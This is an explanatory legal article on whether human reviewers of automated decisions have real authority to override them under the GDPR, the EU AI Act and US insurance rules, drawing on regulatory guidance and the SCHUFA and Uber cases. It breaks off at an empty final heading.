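# Legal requirements that human reviewers have real authority to override automated decisions

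## What it means for a human reviewer to have authority

Organisations use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a course of treatment. Several laws allow this only if a person who can change the result takes part in the decision. The European Union has such laws for data protection and artificial intelligence, and the United States has them for health insurance. Under all of these laws, an organisation can easily place a person in the process, and an outsider can hardly tell whether that person decides anything.

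Suppose a health insurer uses software that compares each request for care with past cases. A patient recovering from a stroke asks for two more weeks in a rehabilitation clinic, and the software recommends refusal. The recommendation appears on an employee's screen, and the employee must approve or change it before any letter goes out.

There is *meaningful human involvement* if the employee takes part in the decision before it takes effect and can really change the outcome. Otherwise, the refusal is a *solely automated decision*, even though a person clicked the button. *Human intervention* comes after the insurer has refused automatically, when the patient objects and a person reviews the refusal. At either stage, to *override* is to set aside or reverse what the system recommended or decided. Official documents do not always distinguish these terms, and some use "intervention" for both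 stages.

### Formal and practical authority

The employee has formal authority if the insurer's rules allow an override. To have practical authority, the employee must also know enough about stroke recovery to judge the request, have access to the patient's file and time to read it, and be able to disagree with the software without being penalized.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave an earlier, precise version of this distinction in economics, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior has formal authority, and a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and then chooses the one she prefers, regardless of the recommendation. The subordinate learns their worth with probability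 *e*. When only the subordinate knows, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, the superior accepts the recommendation, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. Accepting is reasonable because choosing without that knowledge could easily turn out worse.

Her expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The gain from a little more checking is therefore *B*(1 − *eα*), less the extra effort. As the subordinate becomes better informed and more closely aligned with her, *eα* approaches 1 and checking stops being worth the trouble.

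Aghion and Tirole's model describes people, but it also applies if software takes the subordinate's place. If the software always has a recommendation ready (*e* = 1) and the employee establishes the facts in one file out of ten (*E* = 0.1), the software effectively decides nine refusals in ten. Overload and urgency, two of the factors Aghion and Tirole examine, increase that share.

The superior in the model answers to nobody, but a claims employee has a manager who may be counting how many decisions the employee changes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes among common false assumptions about oversight the belief that operators have authority to decide. Operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.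 Sometimes the pressure is open, as in Poland's employment offices between 2014 and 2019, where some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides that the rules allowed.

A reviewer's authority also depends on who controls what the reviewer sees. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams of people and AI systems, makes the general point that whoever selects the evidence and the alternatives can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. If the insurer's software shows the employee a summary containing only the grounds for refusal, it tilts the review toward refusal from the start.

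An outsider could look for evidence of much of a reviewer's authority. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists a task description that explicitly mentions the power to override, a maximum workload per shift, override commands within easy reach, and a record of every override. It also lists a formal power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

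### Four conditions for effective oversight

The most useful breakdown of practical authority comes from a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk. A person oversees a system effectively, on their account, if and only if that person meets four conditions:

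- **A means to intervene.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. What this takes depends on the setting: a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem. A "pseudo-option", such as a button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores by default, does not count.
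- **Access to the relevant information.** The person knows enough about the system, the risk and the likely effect of stepping in. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Agency.** The person can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- **Intentions that fit the role.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. A recruiter who must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness may find that the two aims conflict.

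The EDPS calls the third condition "agency", while Sterz and colleagues call it "self-control", and the two terms differ in substance. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. An override that costs the employee a bonus seems to be a real but unattractive option, because the button works and the employee can press it. The penalty does harm by influencing the employee's intentions. For the EDPS, operators have agency over a system only if they need not fear consequences for overriding it. The EDPS's version would therefore give more support to a lawyer arguing that a penalised override does not count as an override.

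Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given setting, but a regulator or judge eventually has to answer yes or no. They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, though they warn against applying that notion directly in law. If they are right, an employee who lacked the file or the time to read it does not deserve the blame for a wrongful refusal.

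Reviewers' intentions are the hardest of the four for a statute to regulate. The incentives that shape those intentions are easier to find. One example is an *agreement target*, a performance measure that rewards reviewers for matching the system's output or penalises them for departing from it.

### Automation bias and nominal review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses a standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The employee commits an error of commission by approving the refusal although the file shows that the patient cannot yet walk unaided, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Experts are also susceptible. *Stuck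 on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), measured a 7% rate of correct judgments overturned by wrong AI advice among 28 trained pathology experts. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reliable system makes it rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, so the cause is not simply carelessness. The Aghion and Tirole formula implies the same. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list workload, training, interface design and the social environment among the causes, several of which an employer controls. They add that measures against the bias can go too far and lead reviewers to reject good recommendations.

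Nominal review takes place on paper but has no influence on the result. Automation bias can cause it, but so can working conditions, such as a quota that leaves thirty seconds per file or a supervisor who reverses every change. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a gate, a person whose contribution is required for any decision, from a switch, a person who can stop or alter a process that would otherwise run by itself. The insurer's employee is a gate because every refusal requires their click, but they may never affect the result, so a mandatory click does not show that review is real. A high rate of agreement does not prove that review is nominal either, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also approve nearly everything. How reviewers handle the cases the system got wrong is more informative. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*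 (2026) recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

### Four legal techniques

Lawmakers can ban decisions in which no human has a meaningful part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, takes this approach by restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations can avoid the ban by involving a human, so they have a strong incentive to claim that they did, and disputes are about whether the involvement was real. Baum and Laux object that a perfunctory human check could satisfy the wording of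 Article 22. Regulators can close much of that gap by interpretation. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, equates a "solely" automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. On that reading, an organisation cannot avoid the ban by having someone click to approve a decision without considering it.

The EU's AI Act requires *high-risk AI systems* to be designed and staffed for human oversight. These are systems in the uses or products that the Act regulates most strictly without banning them. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the *provider*, which develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The *deployer*, which uses it, must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An inspector does not have to wait for a wrong decision, since a missing override function or an untrained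 reviewer may already be a breach. Baum and Laux think this approach can protect people better than merely requiring a human to be involved in the decision. That depends on whether someone can show what "effective" oversight required in the particular case.

Some statutes reserve the decision for a qualified person. Under California's 2024 law on coverage denials, software may sort and summarise requests, but only someone with the right licence, such as a physician, may refuse one on medical grounds. Such a rule need not mention overriding, because legally the software has made no decision to override. The rule ensures that the reviewer has expertise, but by itself it guarantees neither time nor freedom from penalty, so a doctor who signs refusals in batches can comply in form and still perform a nominal review.

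A law can also regulate the grounds of the decision by requiring that it rest on the individual's own circumstances. The 2024 US federal guidance on algorithms in Medicare Advantage, the public health insurance for older and disabled people that private insurers run under federal contract, takes this approach. Such a rule also need not use the word "override". If the insurer refused the stroke patient solely because similar patients usually leave after two weeks, the refusal breaks the rule whoever signed it. The evidence is in the stated reasons and the medical file, which a patient can often obtain, so nobody has to reconstruct what the reviewer was thinking. But a rule about grounds does not specify who decides, so software that took full account of the patient's record might satisfy it with no human involved, unless another rule required one.

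### Binding law, guidance and enforcement

Binding law creates duties that an authority or a court can enforce. Guidance sets out how an authority understands those duties, or recommends good practice, and ignoring it does not in itself break the law. The EDPS's two documents are the weakest kind of guidance: the 2025 paper disclaims any legal interpretation, and the EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment aid, unsuited to formal compliance assessment. Guidance that interprets a binding rule carries more weight because the authority that issued it will probably apply the same reading when it investigates, though a court may disagree.

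A non-binding requirement can also become binding as a law is drafted. Sterz and colleagues note that in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority appeared only in a recital. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they are not binding. The final Act puts the requirement in Article 26, which is binding.

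Enforcement ordinarily happens through inspections, fines, complaints or lawsuits. In an inspection, an authority examines records and systems and questions staff, often without waiting for anyone to object. It may then impose a fine. An affected person can file a complaint asking the authority to investigate, or sue to have the decision reversed or receive compensation. Few laws make all four routes available to everyone, and each route gives access to different evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias can rarely be proven from a single decision. They expect proof to come mainly from experts who review the conditions of oversight, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. An inspector can demand the time stamps for thousands of refusals, but the stroke patient has only one letter and would normally need a court order to see the other records.

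## European data protection guidance on meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions but does not specify how much human involvement is needed for a decision to fall outside that category. The main guidance on this question is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities. The Working Party revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, later endorsed them. The Dutch and Spanish authorities have since published more detailed criteria.

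### The structure of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Article 29 Working Party treated this as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person does anything. It rejected the narrower reading, which the word "right" leaves open, that organisations may automate such decisions until somebody objects. Its argument rests partly on the exception for explicit consent, because nobody can sensibly consent to processing and object to it at the same time. Under a prohibition, an authority can establish a breach without waiting for a complaint from someone who may not know that software decided the case.

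The ban covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by cancelling a contract, refusing housing benefit or denying entry to a country. The Working Party considers an effect "similarly significant" if the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Refusals of credit, health care, a job or a university place could qualify. Targeted advertising usually does not, although the Working Party thought repeated adverts for high-interest loans might if they were aimed at someone in financial trouble.

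Above that threshold, software may decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The *controller*, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must be able to show this necessity. If another effective and less intrusive method exists, automation is not necessary.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and itself lays down safeguards. Laws against fraud and tax evasion are the usual example.
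- The person has given explicit consent.

The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data. Under Article 22(4), a solely automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the insurer in the stroke patient's case were European, its contract with the patient would not be enough to permit such a decision.

Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Other articles of the GDPR require the controller to tell people that it makes such decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences.

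### Involvement before the decision, intervention after it

The legal effect of human involvement under Article 22 therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the decision. For example, a bank's software might score a loan application. If a loan officer weighs the score against other facts and then decides, the decision is outside Article 22. If the software refuses the loan and the officer looks at the file only after the applicant protests, Article 22 bans the refusal unless one of the three exceptions applies. The officer's review is then only a safeguard that comes with the exception, and even a generous appeals procedure does not take the original refusal outside the ban.

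The Article 29 Working Party sets almost the same standard for both reviews. It expects the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision and to look at all the relevant data. A reviewer who intervenes after the decision must also consider anything the applicant has added. As good practice, the Working Party suggests that the message delivering the decision link to an appeals process with an agreed timescale and a named contact.

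The Working Party describes an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and uses software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A recruiter may then interview everyone on the shortlist with great care, but had no part in rejecting the other applicants, so those rejections were solely automated. The Working Party thought the contract exception might cover such a sift, in which case the rejected applicants would have a right to human intervention.

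### The test in the 2017 guidelines

Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidance, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result". Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". It should come from someone who has "the authority and competence to change the decision" and who considers all the relevant data.

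A reviewer can fail this test in several ways. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to change a score lacks authority. The manager may have the authority but know too little about credit risk to use it. An expert with full authority who sees only the score has not considered all the relevant data. Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions may have no actual influence on the decision.

Under the Working Party's guidelines, the controller "must" ensure that oversight is meaningful, whereas the reviewer "should" have authority and competence and "should" consider the data. A controller could therefore try to argue that its review was meaningful even though one of these elements was weak. The reviewer is not required to disagree with the software. In the Working Party's example of a decision outside the ban, a person reviews what is in effect a recommendation and considers other factors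 before deciding. That person may well follow the recommendation.

The Working Party tells controllers to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their data protection impact assessment so that they can prove they meet the test. This assessment is a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires for processing likely to put people at high risk. The duty is broader than Article 22 because it covers systematic and extensive evaluations of people on which an organisation bases significant decisions, without the word "solely". The Working Party concluded that controllers need an assessment even when a human makes the decision. An inspector can therefore ask a bank for its account of what its loan officers do and check it against the logs, since the bank may have overstated their role.

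### The incentive to claim involvement

A controller benefits from staying outside Article 22 because it then needs none of the three exceptions and doesn't have to provide human intervention on request. It also has no special duty to explain the system's logic, although the Article 29 Working Party calls such an explanation good practice anyway. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the need for a legal basis and the person's right to see the data behind a profile.

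The Working Party itself suggests that a controller that cannot rely on any exception to the ban may still use profiles if it significantly increases the level of human intervention, so that the process is no longer fully automated. This is legitimate, and arguably the purpose of the ban, but a competent reviewer with enough time costs more than a nominal one.

Sham human involvement carries a financial risk for controllers. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Uber's fine of 825 million euros to Article 22. But the applicant's position is weak, because the right to information about the system's logic depends on the decision having been solely automated, and the controller holds the facts that would show this. A false claim of human involvement can therefore deprive the applicant of the information that might have shown the claim to be false.

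### The Dutch and Spanish criteria

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Meaningful Human Intervention* for consultation. The document expands the Working Party's few sentences into dozens of questions for organisations about the reviewer, the technology, the work process and its governance. It mainly covers human involvement before a decision, but the authority considers the same points relevant to review afterwards.

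The Dutch data protection authority is stricter about the data a reviewer must consider than a quick reading of the 2017 guidelines suggests. It says a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no freedom to judge whether further information matters. In one of its examples, software flags a payment as possible fraud because of a misplaced comma. In another, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who could see only the software's inputs might notice the misplaced comma but would not find out about the appointment.

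The authority also looks at when and how the software's output reaches the reviewer. Checking a finished result tends to be less meaningful than earlier involvement, because the software has essentially made the decision already, but a thorough analysis at the end can still count as meaningful involvement. A red risk score may suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything. If a task requires both medical knowledge and an understanding of the algorithm, the authority suggests a team, because one person may not have both.

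The Dutch authority does not consider formal permission to override sufficient. It gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been shown how to change an entry. The authority considers human involvement less meaningful when reviewers face obstacles like this, a strict hierarchy or harsh punishment for mistakes. It wants training to state explicitly that reviewers can reject an output without negative consequences for themselves.

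The Spanish authority, the AEPD, groups its criteria differently, under four headings in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The first, "competence", means legal power rather than skill, which comes under the second heading, training. A prison officer who knows a prisoner well still lacks competence if the officer cannot change either the prediction of the prisoner's reoffending or the parole decision that a judge bases on it. The third heading covers independence and diligence, and the fourth covers the means to do the job, such as information, suitable software and time.

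Independence is the most useful of these for judging whether reviewers have real authority. The AEPD asks whether pressure from inside or outside the organisation keeps reviewers from disputing decisions. Its examples include a limit on how many decisions they may dispute and harm to those who dispute any. An organisation that has invested heavily in a system may also discourage its staff from questioning it.

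According to the AEPD, the procedure must allow a person to step in before the decision takes effect. This may be impossible if software decides at the gate whether a passenger may board a flight. A heavy workload can also leave too little time for review. A reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read about 21 pages a minute for eight hours without a break, and a regulator could reject that arrangement without expert evidence.

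### What the guidance leaves open

Disputes are more likely to concern a reviewer who has six minutes for a file that needs ten than one who must read 21 pages a minute, and none of the authorities gives a figure for the closer case. The Dutch authority states in *Meaningful Human Intervention* that there is no ideal amount of time, because it depends on the context. It regards a minimum number of decisions per day as a warning sign, and it advises organisations to go through the process with reviewers and measure how long they need. If an organisation does this and then sets a quota that allows much less time, its own measurements are good evidence that its reviewers have too little time.

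The appropriate override rate is just as unsettled. The Dutch authority recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an output, but only as a starting point for further investigation, and it sets no minimum. This caution is sensible because two reviewers can have the same override rate without giving people the same protection. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a careful reviewer who catches every error will override 2% of its outputs, but so will a careless one who changes one file in fifty at random.

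The Dutch authority proposes better tests. A controller can plant misleading data or wrong outputs among the real cases and see whether reviewers notice, a method the authority calls mystery shopping. It can ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the output and compare the results. It can also mix in people whom the software did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is a suspect. Planted errors would give the strongest evidence, but the authority only recommends them, and a controller that fears an embarrassing result has little reason to run the test.

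Recording overrides can weaken a reviewer's authority. According to the Dutch authority, a handbook for staff in the Polish employment offices said that the system recorded every change, and fear of punishment for errors made staff reluctant to depart from its result. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves. A log of overrides is among the best evidence an inspector could have, but staff in Poland rarely overrode the system, partly because they knew it recorded their changes.

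The guidance is least clear about staff targets and penalties. The Dutch authority writes that an organisation should not punish reviewers for making a mistake, but also that reviewers may face consequences for incorrect decisions. The two statements are compatible if punishment is separate from ordinary quality control, but the authority does not explain how to distinguish them. Marking down every reviewer who departs from the software more often than their colleagues do would count against an employer under the AEPD's criterion of independence. But neither authority says that such a target by itself makes a decision solely automated.

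The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final tools in July 2025. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents them as practical help for organisations. The consultation version came with a warning that it was not a checklist. The authority acknowledges that the tools do not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly. The first question had already reached the EU's Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores. The authority planned further work on significant effects in 2025.

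### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a working draft of 21 May, shows the Commission's text alongside the member states' changes. The Commission's text would replace the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may" rest solely on automated processing, but "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies.

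The old and new wordings logically forbid the same decisions. The Commission's version would even have settled the old dispute in the Working Party's favour, since "only where" rules out the idea that people must first object. But the new wording replaces a person's right, subject to exceptions, with a controller's permission, subject to conditions. A court might read the exceptions more narrowly than the conditions.

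The Commission's change to the contract exception would have had more effect in practice, because it would have let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. At present, a bank whose loan officers can handle applications may struggle to show that automation is necessary, so it has a reason to keep them involved, or to pretend that it does. Under the proposal, the bank could remove them and rely on the contract exception, and would have less reason to fake human involvement. Refused applicants would gain a clear right to human intervention and to information about the system's logic, but they would lose the loan officer who might have prevented the refusal.

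The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS delivered a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026, when national governments were already redrafting it in the Council of the EU. The Council's first compromise text, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), followed on 20 February. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the "architecture of Article 22".

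The Council of the EU draft of 21 May is consistent with that assessment. Its Article 22 again begins with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, "unless" an exception applies, and it keeps human intervention among the safeguards. But the draft also keeps the Commission's idea about contracts. Under recital 38, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. The controller should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but the recital does not include a human reviewer in that comparison. Because courts use recitals to interpret the binding articles, the draft weakens one of the reasons for having a human decide, even though it restores the form of the old rule.

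The draft's version of Article 22 does not define "solely" or describe what a human must contribute. If legislators adopted it, authorities would still have to use the 2017 guidelines to distinguish real review from rubber-stamping.

After the May text, member states were due to agree a Council position in late June, but Germany and seven others asked for more time, according to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The May text therefore indicates the direction of the talks but cannot be treated as the October mandate. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out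 that every line may still change before they agree.

The existing Article 22 remains in force, and authorities are preparing to apply it. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reported in December 2026 that the European Data Protection Board had chosen automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. Employers who say that a recruiter makes the final choice can expect authorities to ask what that recruiter does.

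## How courts and regulators have judged human review in Europe

The best-known European disputes over Article 22 concern German credit scores and Uber drivers' accounts. In both, a company argued that people made the final decision, and judges had to work out from very little evidence what those people had contributed.

### A credit score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely a person is to pay by comparing the data it holds on them with groups of people who had similar records. Lenders buy the resulting score. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the data secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, so the applicant could not get an explanation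 from either company.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. As Rijo notes, the ruling brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and did not examine what any individual loan officer had done.

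After this ruling, the loan officer's role matters only in determining how strongly the lender relied on the score. Even full authority to lend to someone with a poor score makes little difference if staff hardly ever use it. This test is stricter than the data protection authorities' guidance, under which a high rate of agreement with automated results only justifies a closer look. It may also be unfair to a careful loan officer who would have refused the same people without seeing a score.

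### The German rulings of October 2026

An applicant usually knows that the bank refused but not why, and SCHUFA can always reply that the bank had other reasons. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem in four parallel cases on 21 October 2026.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case, I ZR 227/25. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score of his that it had passed to customers in the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, his stated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference. He sued for an explanation. The regional court in Chemnitz rejected this part of his claim, the higher regional court in Dresden granted some of it, and SCHUFA appealed.

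The Federal Court of Justice agreed that calculating the score was a decision and that SCHUFA had reached it by automated means. It disagreed with the Dresden judges about the third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect. They had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man, but the Federal Court of Justice said a score affects someone significantly only if another company relies decisively on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

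The claimant has to prove this but cannot see how the bank reached its decision, so the court eased the burden of proof. He must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that this company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the company relied decisively on the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges based this approach on the EU principle of effectiveness, which requires that people can enforce their EU rights in practice. Six higher regional courts, including those in Munich and Hamm, had demanded more from claimants.

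The judges also considered whether German banks' statutory duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves implies that a person at the bank always forms an independent view. They answered that the duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The same reasoning would seem to apply to an insurer's written policy that reviewers must exercise their own judgment.

The court established the presumption for claims against a credit bureau. A patient who suspects that an insurer's own reviewer approved an automated decision without really reviewing it would have to persuade a court to extend the presumption. It is also unclear how SCHUFA could rebut the presumption without help from the bank, whose records might show another reason for the refusal, such as the applicant's lack of income.

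Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA formally won. The court allowed all four of its appeals and sent the cases back to Dresden, where the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The Dresden court must also look into the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the consumer's own information, in which case no company would have received it or relied on it.

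If a claimant proves that a decision was automated, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the types against one another. It does not have to disclose a complex formula, but it cannot refuse to explain its method just by calling it a trade secret. The Court of Justice had already ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must put a trade secret claim before an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

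### Section 37a of the German data protection act

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the October rulings. It replaces an older rule and allows some solely automated decisions based on scores. Germany's data protection authorities published their joint interpretation six days after it took effect, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026).

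The authorities read section 37a as the kind of exception to Article 22's ban that the GDPR allows national law to create. It does not by itself make the use of someone's data lawful, so a company that calculates or uses scores still needs one of the GDPR's general legal bases, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. The authorities cite the SCHUFA judgment to support their view that a national law could not go further than this.

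Lenders that meet the conditions of section 37a no longer need a human to comply with Article 22, so they have less reason to stage a review. The authorities also want companies that rely on legitimate interests to take account of the reasoning behind section 37a's two lists of criteria, whether or not the score feeds an automated decision. Under this approach, a bank could not avoid the lists by having a loan officer nominally make the decision. The authorities' resolution does not bind the courts.

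The new exception probably leaves the right to an explanation intact. In its October rulings, the Federal Court of Justice treated that right as applying whether or not the automated decision was lawful.

### Uber's fraud reviewers

The Dutch litigation between Uber and its drivers is closer to the usual case, in which an employee reviews what software has flagged. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers.

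Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the procedure as Uber described it. Software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the decision, under internal protocols that required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. Three of the drivers received messages that gave no details of the alleged fraud, and Uber told all four that its decision was final.

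In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found for Uber. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company told the judges that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that closing an account required a unanimous decision by two employees. The court accepted this and concluded that the human involvement was meaningful. On paper, the arrangement was good because the reviewers could decide, had to agree, and had instructions to look at other facts.

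On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in favour of three of the four drivers, finding that Uber had not shown that its human review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's team in Kraków had talked to a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation.

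The remaining driver lost. Uber's statement that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account was undisputed, so the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really taken part. An interview is decent evidence, because a driver can mention things that the software never recorded, such as a closed road. But it doesn't show that the conversation influenced the result, since staff who had already made up their minds could hold the same one. A company that has read the judgment might also think a short phone call is enough.

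The court gave two related judgments on the same day. According to TaxiPoint, they concerned six Uber drivers and three drivers for Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company, who had asked for access to their personal data. The Ola case was about information such as the company's fraud scores, not closed accounts.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) considers the three judgments a partial victory for drivers. The court required disclosure of the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, and it rejected trade secrets as a blanket defence. But it limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

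Uber still did not give the drivers their information after they won. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the company sent further details of the human review that the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic, and kept arguing that the decisions were not automated. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

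### The fine of 825 million euros

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists two breaches in incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber had made solely automated decisions about drivers, contrary to Article 22, and had not told them enough about those decisions, contrary to Article 13. Uber has stopped both practices and has appealed, but no court has given a final ruling.

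The Dutch authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Its French counterpart, the CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The decision gives little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be, because the Dutch authority found that these deactivations had no reviewer. The Amsterdam appeal judges had looked at a later stage, the permanent closure of accounts for fraud, which did involve Uber staff.

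Uber responds in Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes fraud suspensions and other years.

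The authority and Uber disagree about what happened in the permanent deactivations, so Uber's internal records could be important in the appeal. Uber's defence looks weaker for temporary suspensions, since a driver can dispute one only after losing access to the app. Uber might argue that a brief suspension has no significant effect, but the authorities say that a blocked driver cannot earn through Uber in the meantime.

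The appeal also makes the final amount uncertain. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or was still being challenged by companies. The article puts Uber's fine at about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover, a little under half of the 4% maximum. The same French complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023 and 290 million in 2024, and Uber is contesting both.

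### How the facts came to light

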